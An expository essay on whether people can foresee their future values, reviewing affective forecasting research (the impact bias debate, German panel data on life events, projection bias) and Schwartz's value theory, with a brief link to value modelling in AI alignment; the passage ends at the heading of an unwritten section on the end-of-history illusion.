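# Whether people can know what they will value: affective forecasting, transformative experience and aspiration

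## What knowing one's future values would involve

People make long-term plans partly based on what they expect to care about later. A student choosing a profession or a couple moving abroad relies on some idea of who they will be when they live with the result. Several fields study how reliable these expectations are. Psychologists who work on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings, compare what people expected to feel with what they later felt. Philosophers who write about transformative experience discuss events such as becoming a parent, which may change the values a person would use to judge them. Another philosopher, Agnes Callard, has written about aspiration, the effort to acquire a value that one so far grasps only in part. The subject also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with people's values. An assistant that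 serves someone for years needs a value model, a representation of what that person values, and those values may change.

Someone who can predict a later value must still decide whether it should carry any weight today. A graduate may know that ten years in a bank would make him care more about money, and he may count that as a reason to stay out of banking.

### Feelings, preferences, values and hopes

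A feeling is a passing state such as joy, boredom or dread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". A value is broader and lasts longer. It is something a person treats as important and as a reason for acting. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, similarly defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Honesty, unlike wanting a coffee, fits this definition because it can matter at work, at home and among strangers.

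A stated hope is what a person says she wants her future life or self to be like. On the standard analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hope* (2017), to hope for an outcome is to want it and believe it is possible. A patient can hope for a miraculous cure without expecting one, so a stated hope need not be a forecast.

Each of the four can change while the others stay the same. A father who has been awake since three in the morning may feel only irritation at his daughter but value her as much as he did the day before. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes a case in which only a preference changes: someone buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, then stops believing it and loses her reason to prefer that brand, though she cares about her teeth as much as ever. A hope can also end when a belief changes. A woman who learns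 that she cannot bear a child no longer hopes to, if hoping for something requires believing it possible, though she may value parenthood as much as before.

A person's values can change while their habits stay the same. A man might give up meat for his cholesterol and later come to think that killing animals for food is wrong. *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* offers some evidence on such cases by comparing people who avoided meat for their health with people who avoided it on moral grounds. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting and gave more reasons for avoiding it, but the two groups unexpectedly liked meat about equally. The comparison did not follow anyone through a conversion, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a new value is just a new taste. The difference in disgust suggests that some feelings do accompany the value.

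### The lawyer's four questions

A 30-year-old lawyer who is unsure about having children might hope to become, over the next decade, a patient parent who cares less about her career. Caring less about her career would be a change in values, but patience is closer to a trait. Schwartz distinguishes the two, since someone can value creativity without being creative. So she might come to care less about her career without becoming patient, or become patient and care about her career as much as before.

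Predicting how she will feel means describing her moods on an ordinary Tuesday with a toddler, and again when the child leaves home. Such predictions are called affective forecasts, and people make systematic errors in them.

A woman could correctly predict how much motherhood will change her values and be wrong about everything else, including the direction of the change. Absolute change is the size of a shift regardless of its sign, while directional change includes the sign. Suppose motherhood lowers her concern for her career by two points on some scale and raises her sister's by two. Their average directional change is zero, and their average absolute change is two.

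She would need to know what her new values will be. She hopes to become less ambitious, but she might find that she wants above all to provide for the child, and care more about her income than ever. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher L. A. Paul holds that a prospective parent cannot learn from other parents' testimony what being herself will be like after she has a child.

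A lawyer deciding whether to have a child could know exactly how her values would change and still not know which values should count in the decision. Suppose she learned, beyond doubt, that a child would halve her interest in the law. She could take that as a reason to stop worrying about the partnership she might miss, or equally as a reason against having a child, since she would lose something she now loves. Her choice depends on how much authority she gives to the values she would come to have.

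### Watching and asking

We usually learn what someone values by watching what she does or by asking her. Economists have a precise version of the first method, called revealed preference theory. It grew out of Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preferences in terms of choices, with no reference to mental states. Under its simplest rule, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chose X from some set of options that also contained Y.

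The lawyer works until nine most evenings when she could have gone home, so by this rule she ranks work at least as high as going home. She has not had a child, so she ranks childlessness at least as high as parenthood. The rule cannot distinguish putting off having a child from deciding against it, or show whether she works late because of ambition, debt, fear of a senior partner or habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the related objection that a complex choice, such as what to study, depends on what a person believes it will lead to as well as on how she ranks the results. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) adds that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices that people meet in real life, and that people prefer some things that harm them.

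These gaps carry over to AI systems. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), approaches that start from human preferences dominate the theory and practice of alignment, and their proponents list preference change and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour among the open problems. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current methods for fine-tuning language models on people's preferences treat those preferences as homogeneous and static. An assistant that learned only from the lawyer's calendar would become good at protecting her late evenings, even if she had hoped all along to get out of them, because its data would not include that hope. Asking her what she hopes for might reveal it, because she can answer about a life she has never had the chance to choose.

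Asking people what they value has its own faults, because they may report what they approve of, which can differ from what they value. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, starts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, on which valuing something for its own sake takes a belief that it is good, a susceptibility to emotions about it, a sense that those emotions are fitting, and a readiness to treat facts about it as reasons for acting. Many philosophers accept that a person can have the belief without the other three, and Kubala argues that a person can also have those three without the belief. In the paper's example, Rafael thinks professional sport is worthless but gets caught up in a football tournament while living in Munich. He spends his time on matches and takes his disappointment at Germany's defeat to be fitting, yet still denies that following football is a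 worthy pursuit. The lawyer could be in either position. Her hope may express a belief that patient parents are admirable, with little motivation behind it, and she may be devoted to courtroom work that she would call trivial.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, describes a survey measure of materialism in which researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs". This substantially changed how many people counted as materialists, and which item produced more of them depended on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often assemble their preferences while answering, so asking about a preference is also a way of influencing it. If an assistant asked the lawyer every week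 whether she was growing more patient, the repeated question might partly shape her later answers.

The present, while she is undecided, may be a good time to ask. Schwartz (2022) holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, but become aware of them when an action has conflicting implications for things they cherish.

### Schwartz's ten basic values

Researchers need a fixed list of values to compare a person's values with other people's, or with her own ten years later. Schwartz's theory lists ten basic values, each expressing a different goal.

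| Value | What the person aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself, creating, exploring | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success that proves competence by social standards | Self-enhancement |
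| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
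| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbours such as achievement and power go together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict in action. Achievement can conflict with benevolence, because pursuing one's own success often gets in the way of helping people who need it. The lawyer's hope follows this pattern, since it involves valuing benevolence more and achievement less. In later work with Vecchione, Davidov and colleagues, Schwartz divided the circle into 19 narrower values.

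Two questionnaires measure the ten values. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 56 or 57 items, such as equality and pleasure, and respondents rate each as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire avoids abstract terms by describing 40 people and what matters to them. Respondents say how similar each person is to themselves. People's answers are somewhat related to how they act. When 90 participants in Israel played a money-sharing game, 87% of those who rated benevolence high and power low cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other groups.

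Researchers usually subtract each person's own average from her ratings, so that the scores show her priorities. A value's score can therefore fall merely because others rose. If the lawyer has a child and comes to care intensely about her family, her achievement score may drop even though she cares about the law as much as before. "Cares less about her career" could mean that she cares less about it than she used to, or only that she cares less about it relative to her other values. Anyone who wants to use her hope as a guide should find out which.

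Schwartz also proposes that people tend to come to care more about values their circumstances let them pursue and less about values their circumstances block. Security and power are exceptions, and become more important to people when they are hard to attain. A parent whose working hours shrink might therefore come to care less about achievement. This leaves open whether the lawyer, at 30, should give less weight to a value because she would later lose the chance to act on it.

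### Comparing age groups and following the same people

Schwartz reports that age correlated at +0.33 with tradition, −0.37 with stimulation and −0.26 with achievement among about 35,000 people in 20 countries. These data are cross-sectional, meaning that they cover people of different ages at one time, whereas a longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly. Schwartz names three possible sources of such age differences: life stage, physical ageing, and cohort, meaning the historical conditions in which a generation grew up. A survey at a single date cannot separate the three. Older respondents may have held their priorities since adolescence, so the lawyer cannot conclude from these correlations that her ambition will fade.

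For example, *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, which compares people aged 18 to 75, finds that hedonism declines continuously from younger to older respondents. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. At the start, people born between 1980 and 1992 scored about 0.60 on hedonism, relative to their own average rating, and people born between 1925 and 1945 scored about 0.08. If ageing had produced that gap, the younger group's score should have fallen over the next 12 years, but no generation's score did. The youngest group had only 106 members, but the result fits a difference between generations much better than an effect of ageing.

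The longitudinal evidence on careers is mixed. The Dutch data show no average change in achievement for any generation. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years, and found that self-enhancement values declined with age and that all values kept changing up to about age 40. Differences between the measures may explain part of the disagreement. One German questionnaire asked about success in one's job, whereas the Dutch achievement score combined being capable, being intellectual and having a sense of accomplishment, all of which a person could still value after losing interest in her job.

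Following the same people over time also has problems. The Dutch analysis used only the 24% of the original sample who had completed every survey, and they were older and slightly better educated than the people who began. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, suspected that people with strong social values might be more likely to stay in the panel. They reanalysed it with 10,860 people, whose records were shorter, averaging 3.1 surveys each. They also found that individual adults' values change, and that they change more among younger adults. They warn that available methods cannot fully separate the effects of ageing and cohort from those of events that affect everyone at once, such as a pandemic.

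Averages can also hide people who change in opposite directions. Average hedonism stayed flat in the Dutch panel, but the correlation between people's scores in 2008 and 2020 was only 0.43. Noise in the questionnaire probably explains some of the low correlation, since the correlation between 2008 and 2009 was only 0.50. The results leave room for real individual change, but less than the 12-year correlation alone would suggest.

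None of these studies compared people's later values with the values they had expected to hold. To find out whether the lawyer can foresee her later values, a researcher would need her prediction at 30 as well as her ratings at 40.

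## Predicting how one will feel

Psychologists have collected such forecasts and later reports mainly about feelings, usually over days or weeks. They have studied exam grades, elections and football matches far more often than the birth of a child. The work still bears on the lawyer's choice, because part of what she imagines about life with a toddler is how she would feel.

An affective forecast contains several predictions. If the lawyer expects to be happy after a birth, she predicts a valence (the feeling will be pleasant), perhaps a specific emotion (tenderness rather than relief), an intensity and a duration. Recent studies add frequency, or how often the emotion returns. The lawyer could correctly predict great tenderness and still misjudge how much of an ordinary week it would fill.

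People are rarely wrong about whether a familiar event, such as failing an exam, will feel good or bad. The debate has been about how well they predict the intensity and duration of the feeling. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate either one the impact bias. Most of the studies below measured only happiness or unhappiness, so they offer little evidence on whether people can predict specific emotions, such as guilt rather than sadness.

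### Why events affect people less than they expect

In the best-known illustration, published in 1998, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors to predict how happy they would be, in general, in the years after a university granted or refused them tenure, a permanent post. They compared these forecasts with reports from academics who had already had their decision. Those who had been refused tenure were happier than the forecasters expected to be in their place. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, later calculated that the forecasts overshot by 0.69 standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one.

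One group made the forecasts and another reported how they felt afterwards. If the academics who were refused the post had cared less about it to begin with than the forecasters did, they would have been less upset than the forecasters would have been, and the forecasts would be less wrong than they look.

Research on illness has found a similar gap between predicted and actual feelings. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues had 49 pairs of dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods on handheld computers for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to feel much worse than the patients reported feeling. With so few pairs, the researchers could have missed a modest difference in mood, but not one as large as the healthy people expected.

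Part of the explanation is focalism, the tendency to focus on one event and overlook the others that will also affect how one feels. An academic who imagines being denied tenure pictures the letter and the embarrassment of telling her colleagues. She doesn't picture a dentist's appointment or a friend's wedding, so she bases her forecast only on how the refusal would make her feel. A year later, she spends most of her time on other things, which also affect her mood, and she thinks about the refusal only now and then.

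Wilson and colleagues tested this idea on college football fans in 2000. As Levine and colleagues describe it, the fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Fans who first wrote out how long they would spend on classes, friends and meals in the days after the game made more moderate forecasts, though these were still too extreme.

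A diary of that kind should do less to correct immune neglect. After a bad event, people look for ways to make it bearable. The academic decides that the committee was biased, or that she never liked the city. Gilbert and colleagues compare these defences to an immune system. People leave the defences out of their forecasts because they hardly notice them at work. Immune neglect should therefore make people too gloomy about bad events without making them too hopeful about good ones.

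People also adapt to both good and bad circumstances. A widower's flat may be as quiet in the fifth year as in the first, but the quiet affects him less. Someone who bases a forecast on the first months will miss this change, even if she remembers that she will have other things to think about. In practice the three explanations overlap, since coping with a loss is one way people adapt to it.

People can also underestimate a future feeling. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which people enjoyed talking to a stranger more than they had predicted, or reacted more strongly than expected when the experience included something they had not imagined, such as the smell of baking cookies. Overlooking such a detail leads people to expect too little feeling, although overlooking distractions has the opposite effect.

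### The dispute over "in general"

Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that researchers had partly created the bias with their own questions. Researchers usually ask someone to imagine an event and predict how happy she will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later, they ask how happy she is in general, without mentioning the event. The two questions have almost the same wording, but someone who has just imagined losing tenure may take the first to mean "how will you feel about losing tenure?" She then predicts her feelings about the event but reports her general happiness, and the difference looks like a forecasting error.

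This mistake differs from focalism, in which a person understands the question but wrongly expects the event to dominate her mood. On Levine and colleagues' account, a person misunderstands the question, and her answer may be correct for the question she thinks she was asked.

One study involved 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, some students predicted how happy they would be in general if Obama won, and others predicted how happy they would be about his winning. The wording of the question made almost no difference. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 for general happiness and 7.50 for happiness about the win, while McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

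After the election, the accuracy of students' forecasts depended on how the question was worded. Students asked about their general happiness showed the usual bias of overestimating an event's effect, especially McCain's supporters, who were happier than they had predicted by 1.44 standard deviations. But students asked how they felt about Obama's victory had forecast their feelings well. McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected.

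The correlation between students' predicted and reported feelings was 0.89 when the later question mentioned the election and 0.30 when it did not. The 0.89 overstates how well students knew themselves, because it pools supporters of both candidates. Students could raise that correlation just by knowing which candidate they preferred.

Levine and colleagues asked another group of students how they had interpreted the question. Of those who had predicted their happiness "in general" after an election, 75% to 81%, depending on the wording of the options, said they had taken it to be about the result.

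A third group predicted how they would feel in the week after an exam grade. Most received a lower grade than they expected. Those who answered the usual question predicted a general happiness of 4.42 and reported 6.36. Other students first said how happy they would be about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, so they were less likely to read the general question as another question about the grade. They predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03. The two added questions reduced the error by about two-thirds.

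The team also combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the team had omitted studies that contradicted its claim, classified others badly, miscoded some, and merged conditions designed to produce opposite effects. Wilson and Gilbert recalculated some of the results. The table gives the average overestimate in standard deviations, with a dash where the rejoinder by Levine and colleagues includes no recalculated figure.

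| How researchers asked about the actual feeling | Levine and colleagues | Wilson and Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 | – |
| In general, immediately | 0.16 | – |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies |

Wilson and Gilbert offered other explanations for the experiments' results. People who expect an event to affect them strongly may focus on it and therefore read the question as being about the event, in which case focalism would be the cause of the misreading. The extra questions in the exam study might likewise have worked by widening the students' attention.

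Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) answer these points with further data in their rejoinder, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. Students who rated the election as more important were no more likely to misread the question. The extra questions in the exam study mentioned only the grade, and the students who answered them expected to think about it as often as the other students did. Levine and colleagues also argue that, even with Wilson and Gilbert's corrections, the overestimate stays larger for general questions after a delay.

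Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call a report delayed because two minutes had passed, so Levine and colleagues ran a new experiment. In it, 94 people read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full article. They predicted 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the article and rated how bad they felt. Those who did so at once gave 4.33, those who first answered some questions about the writing gave 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video gave 2.93.

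Levine and colleagues conclude that the forecast was about right for the moment of reading. The 0.59-point gap at that moment was not statistically significant, but it was in the direction Wilson and Gilbert would expect. The experiment also suggests that such a forecast may hold only briefly, since two minutes of neutral video lowered the feeling by 1.4 points.

The two sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their lives in general. They disagree about whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel when they think about it. The 2019 study by Lench and colleagues, who include two of the original critics, measured these separately. Two weeks before an exam, 643 students predicted how they would feel two days after learning their grade. They overestimated the intensity of their feeling about the grade by 0.36 points on a nine-point scale, its effect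 on their overall mood by 0.55, and its frequency by 1.16. The overestimate was 2.02 points on the traditional "in general" question.

These figures show that the traditional question greatly exaggerates the bias. But the error in intensity, though small, was statistically significant, so Wilson and Gilbert were right that people overestimate even how strongly they will feel about the event itself. In a companion study of 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election, people again predicted intensity most accurately, and they overestimated the election's effect on their mood by more as time passed.

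Forecasts of intensity may stay accurate over longer periods. Dore et al. (2016) had people predict how they would feel several years later about the September 11 attacks, and Lench and colleagues count this among the studies that found accurate forecasts. The participants had already lived with their feelings about the attacks, an advantage the lawyer lacks when she imagines having a child.

### Five years after a wedding or a death

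Someone planning her life needs to know how she will feel years from now as well as days from now. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) uses the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large survey in which interviewers ask the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. Between 1991 and 2004 they also asked how satisfied people expected to be in five years. Neither question mentions a marriage or a bereavement, so the survey is much less open to the objection that the wording draws attention to the event. Life satisfaction is a judgement about one's life rather than a passing feeling, so a person can be satisfied with her life even on a miserable afternoon.

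Odermatt and Stutzer compared the forecast each person made in the first interview after an event with the satisfaction people reported five years later. They measured both as changes from the person's own level more than three years before the event, so that lifelong optimists and pessimists would not distort the result. They also adjusted for age, region and calendar year.

To express how much of the later adjustment people failed to foresee, they calculate

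α = (P − A₅) / (A₀ − A₅).

Here P is the change people expect for five years ahead, A₀ is the actual change in the first year, and A₅ is the actual change five years later. If people foresee everything, P equals A₅ and α is 0. If they expect to stay exactly as they are, P equals A₀ and α is 1. For widowhood, the calculation is (−0.617 − 0.017) / (−1.241 − 0.017), which gives 0.50. This approach adapts an economic model of projection bias.

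| Event | Change in the first year | Change expected in five years | Actual change after five years | Adjustment not foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | 50% |
| Unemployment, any cause | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | 33% |
| Unemployment after a plant closure | −1.08 | −0.63 | −0.14 | 52% |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | 56% |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | 48% |
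| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | No significant error |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | No significant error |

Newly widowed people expected to recover about half of the satisfaction they had lost, and on average they recovered all of it. People with a new disability recovered only part of theirs, but more than they had expected. Newly married people expected to keep more of their gain in satisfaction than they did. The errors for disability and marriage are significant only at the 10% level, and the error for marriage shrinks to about a third of its size among people who gave both a forecast and a later report.

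The plant closures are a check on the result for unemployment. Gloomy people might lose their jobs more often, and their gloom could then be mistaken for a forecasting error. When a plant closes, cheerful workers lose their jobs too, and the error among people who lost their jobs this way was more than twice as large.

People who separated expected to recover completely and did. This counts against the idea that people generally fail to foresee adaptation. It also weakens another explanation of the errors, that respondents had just rated their present satisfaction and may have adjusted that number only slightly to make their forecasts. Odermatt and Stutzer argue that this should have produced the same error after separation and divorce.

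Unexpected remarriages cannot explain why widowed people were too pessimistic. Among those still widowed after five years, forecasts were too low by 0.63 points, almost exactly as in the whole group. People who remained disabled were too pessimistic by 0.32 points. The long-term unemployed did not adapt and, if anything, had been too hopeful, though that group is small. Much of the recovery from unemployment in the table therefore probably came from finding work.

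If people mispredicted mainly because they overlooked their defences against bad news (immune neglect), they should foresee a much smaller share of their adjustment to widowhood than of their adjustment to marriage. The two shares are nearly equal, which fits a general neglect of adaptation better, but the estimate for marriage is too uncertain to decide between the two explanations.

People might also start to use the scale differently. A man who rates his life a 7 after becoming disabled might mean something more modest than he meant by a 7 before. Odermatt and Stutzer compared people's ratings with their later recollections of the same year and found no sign of such a shift after widowhood or unemployment. They could not usefully test for it after disability, where the worry is most natural.

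All these forecasts came after the event. The widows already knew what widowhood was like when they predicted how they would feel about their lives five years later, and they were still wrong by more than half a point. The lawyer would have to make her forecast without such experience.

### Getting the ranking right

So far accuracy has meant absolute accuracy, or how closely a forecast matches the later report. The psychologists Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling proposed also looking at relative accuracy, or how far the people who predict the strongest feelings go on to have them. They reanalysed the raw data of 16 studies in which 1,074 participants had each made a forecast and later reported on the same event. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* reports that people look better at forecasting on the relative measure than on the absolute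 one.

Suppose five students predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, how unhappy they will be if they fail an exam, and all of them fail.

| Student | Predicted unhappiness | Actual unhappiness | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Bilal | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Chloe | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Daniel | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Esther | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Every student overestimated how unhappy they would be, by 2.8 points on average, so their absolute accuracy was poor. But their forecasts ranked them correctly, from Anna, the unhappiest, to Esther, the least unhappy, and the correlation between predicted and actual unhappiness was 0.98. A tutor could therefore use the forecasts to decide whom to visit first, but would need to subtract about three points to estimate how Anna would feel.

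Gosling gives a similar example, in which an HIV clinic uses its clients' forecasts to decide who will need the most support after a positive test. Real forecasts would help the clinic less than the students' forecasts help the tutor. According to Levine and colleagues, the average correlation in Mathieu and Gosling's analysis was 0.28, so forecasts account for about 8% of the variation in what people later feel. The clinic would do better using forecasts than choosing clients at random, but it would miss many of those who took the news worst.

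A group's forecasts can also have good absolute accuracy but poor relative accuracy. When students in the exam study by Levine and colleagues predicted how they would feel about a disappointing grade, their average forecast (4.34) was close to their average report (4.04). Yet across all the grades, the correlation between individual forecasts and reports was only 0.31. Some students felt worse than they had predicted and others felt better, so the errors largely cancelled out in the average.

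The lawyer has to compare two possible futures of her own, and neither measure quite fits that task. Relative accuracy, as Mathieu and Gosling use it, compares different people facing the same event. She will still rank her futures correctly if she overestimates her happiness with a child and without one by the same amount, but she may choose the wrong one if she overestimates her happiness only in the future she pictures more vividly.

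### Who predicts well

Researchers have looked for traits that make someone a good forecaster, with mixed results. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked 295 people to predict how they would feel shortly after an event in their own lives, such as a grandson's first birthday or giving relatives bad medical news. Each event was four weeks away and almost certain to happen. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), participants predicted 6.99 on average and reported 7.49 on the day.

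People felt better than they had expected after both good and bad events, and the gap was larger after bad ones. This is the impact bias for bad events, but it is the reverse of that bias for good events, where people underestimated their pleasure.

Only whether the event was good or bad explained the errors. Extraversion, neuroticism, optimism and emotional intelligence did not, nor did the importance of the event or how often the person had been through it before. The result for emotional intelligence conflicts with earlier studies reviewed by Christophe and Hansenne, in which people with high emotional intelligence forecast more accurately.

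The scoring may explain some of the conflict. Christophe and Hansenne kept the sign of each error, so people who guessed three points too high or three points too low received opposite scores, although they were equally inaccurate. A trait that reduces errors in both directions could easily go undetected.

People may also fail to allow for their own temperament. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) asked people to predict how happy they would be after starting or ending a romantic relationship. They also measured people's anxious attachment, which is roughly a tendency to worry about being abandoned. More anxious people expected about as much happiness from a new relationship as less anxious people did, but among those who had entered one, the more anxious were less happy. The results for break-ups were similar but less consistent.

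Odermatt and Stutzer cite two analyses of the German panel in which young people overestimated their life satisfaction five years ahead and older people gradually came to underestimate theirs. A 30-year-old lawyer who feels sure that life will get better should perhaps discount that feeling a little, whatever she decides.

### Asking someone who has been there

One way to avoid errors of imagination is to ask someone who has had the experience. Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues tested this in 2009 at a speed-dating event. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a short date with a particular man. Some had his photograph and profile, while others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group predicted more accurately.

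In a further experiment, people about to receive a peer's evaluation of them also predicted their reaction better if they knew how someone else had felt after an evaluation than if they had seen their own evaluation in advance. Participants nevertheless believed that information about the event would be the better guide.

The impact bias arises because people leave out distractions and coping when they imagine an event. A report from someone who has been through it already reflects both. Similarly, a new widow who used the average recovery of widows in the German panel as her forecast would probably predict her satisfaction in five years more accurately than if she trusted her present expectation.

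The method works best when the two people are alike in ways that affect how they will feel. Two women at the same speed-dating event probably want similar things from five minutes with a stranger, but the lawyer and her neighbour with three children may want very different things from the next twenty years. The work on anxious attachment also suggests that similar relationships can make some people happier than others. It would help the lawyer to ask several parents and give more weight to those who once shared her doubts.

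### From a feeling to a value

Even a mistaken forecast of one's feelings can be evidence of what one values now. If the lawyer expects that losing the partnership would devastate her, she probably cares about it now, even if she would recover within a year. On Scheffler's account, valuing something includes being susceptible to emotions about it. Lench and colleagues cite evidence that the intensity of an emotion depends closely on how important the event seems to the person. The intensity she predicts is therefore better evidence of what she values than the duration she predicts, and intensity is also what people predict best.

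How a person expects to feel is not conclusive evidence of what they value. People dread the dentist without particularly valuing anything the dread is about, and a man may be devoted to a cause he expects will mostly bore him. If a lawyer predicts that losing her partnership would make her miserable, it would be worth asking whether the misery would be about losing the work or about having to tell her father.

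People may also continue to value something after their mood recovers. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their feelings some months before and some months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Their everyday emotions had not changed, but when the researchers asked about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. Similarly, the widows in the German panel may still have cared about their husbands after regaining their former satisfaction. Someone who correctly predicts that she would be satisfied again five years after losing her partner has learned something about her resilience, but almost nothing about how much she values her partner.

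In laboratory experiments, Lench and colleagues found that people mispredicted how strongly they would feel about an event when its importance to them changed in the meantime. They mispredicted how often they would have those feelings when they thought about the event more or less than they had expected. An error about intensity may therefore be a sign that what matters to a person has shifted, while an error about frequency can occur without such a shift. To predict how strongly she will feel about a lost promotion at 40, the lawyer would have to know how much promotions will matter to her by then.

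Even a perfect forecast of a feeling would not settle how much weight that feeling deserves. Suppose a mountain guide learns, correctly, that five years after losing the use of her legs she would be about as satisfied with her life as she is today. She can stop fearing a lifetime of misery. But if she values climbing for its own sake, and not for the satisfaction it gives her, the forecast gives her little reason to take more risks when climbing.

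## Predicting how much one will change

The lawyer's simplest prediction is that promotions will matter to her at 40 about as much as they do now. Economists use the term "projection bias" for a milder form of this assumption, in which people expect their tastes to change less than they will. Psychologists have made a broader claim, called the end-of-history illusion, which also covers personality and values. It holds that people expect to change less in the future than they have in the past, or than they actually will. Sales records and experiments on appetite provide good evidence for projection bias. The evidence for the end-of-history illusion is weaker, mainly because it is hard to measure how much change a person expects.

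### Projection bias

The standard model comes from Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). They observed that people usually know in which direction their tastes will move but underestimate how far. Their formula is

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state.

Utility is the satisfaction a person gets from something, and her state is whatever shapes her tastes at the time, such as hunger, habit or mood. The parameter α runs from 0, if she foresees the whole change in her tastes, to 1, if she foresees none of it, as in Odermatt and Stutzer's adaptation of the model.

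Suppose making partner would be worth 8 to the lawyer with her present tastes but will be worth only 2 to her at 40. If α is 0.5, she predicts (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 8) = 5, so she foresees only half of the fall in value. Suppose also that a part-time post is worth 4 to her today and will still be worth 4 at 40. She will expect to prefer partnership and may spend her thirties working towards it, but at 40 she will prefer the part-time post.

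Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998) in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch, when they were full, and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The snack would arrive at one of those two times. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, over an apple or a banana.

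| | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Workers in the same state on both occasions had no change of taste to predict, so the shares who chose the unhealthy snack (78% when hungry, 26% when full) can stand for people's true tastes in each state. If workers who were full but expected to be hungry had predicted their tastes correctly, 78% of them would have chosen the unhealthy snack, but only 56% did. They foresaw 30 points of a 52-point change, which gives an α of about 0.42. For workers who were hungry but expected to be full, α was about 0.31. These figures are rough because percentages are not utilities. Both groups predicted the direction of the change but underestimated its size, even though they had had thousands of afternoons to learn how hunger affects them.

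The same bias seems to affect what people buy. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) estimates that customers were 3.95% more likely to return a cold-weather item if the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F (17°C) lower. Someone who orders a coat on a freezing day apparently overestimates how much she will want it in ordinary weather. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, which draws on more than forty million vehicle sales, finds that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affects whether people choose a convertible or a four-wheel drive.

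Hunger and the wish for a warm coat come and go in a familiar cycle, but a person's values may shift only once, and she may not know in which direction. The model assumes that she knows the direction. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception, because people seem to expect to get used to it, but some studies find that they grow more irritated instead. The lawyer could make this kind of error. If she expects the value she places on partnership to fall from 8 to 5, but it rises to 9 because she now wants above all to provide for a child, no α between 0 and 1 describes her mistake.

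### The end-of-history illusion

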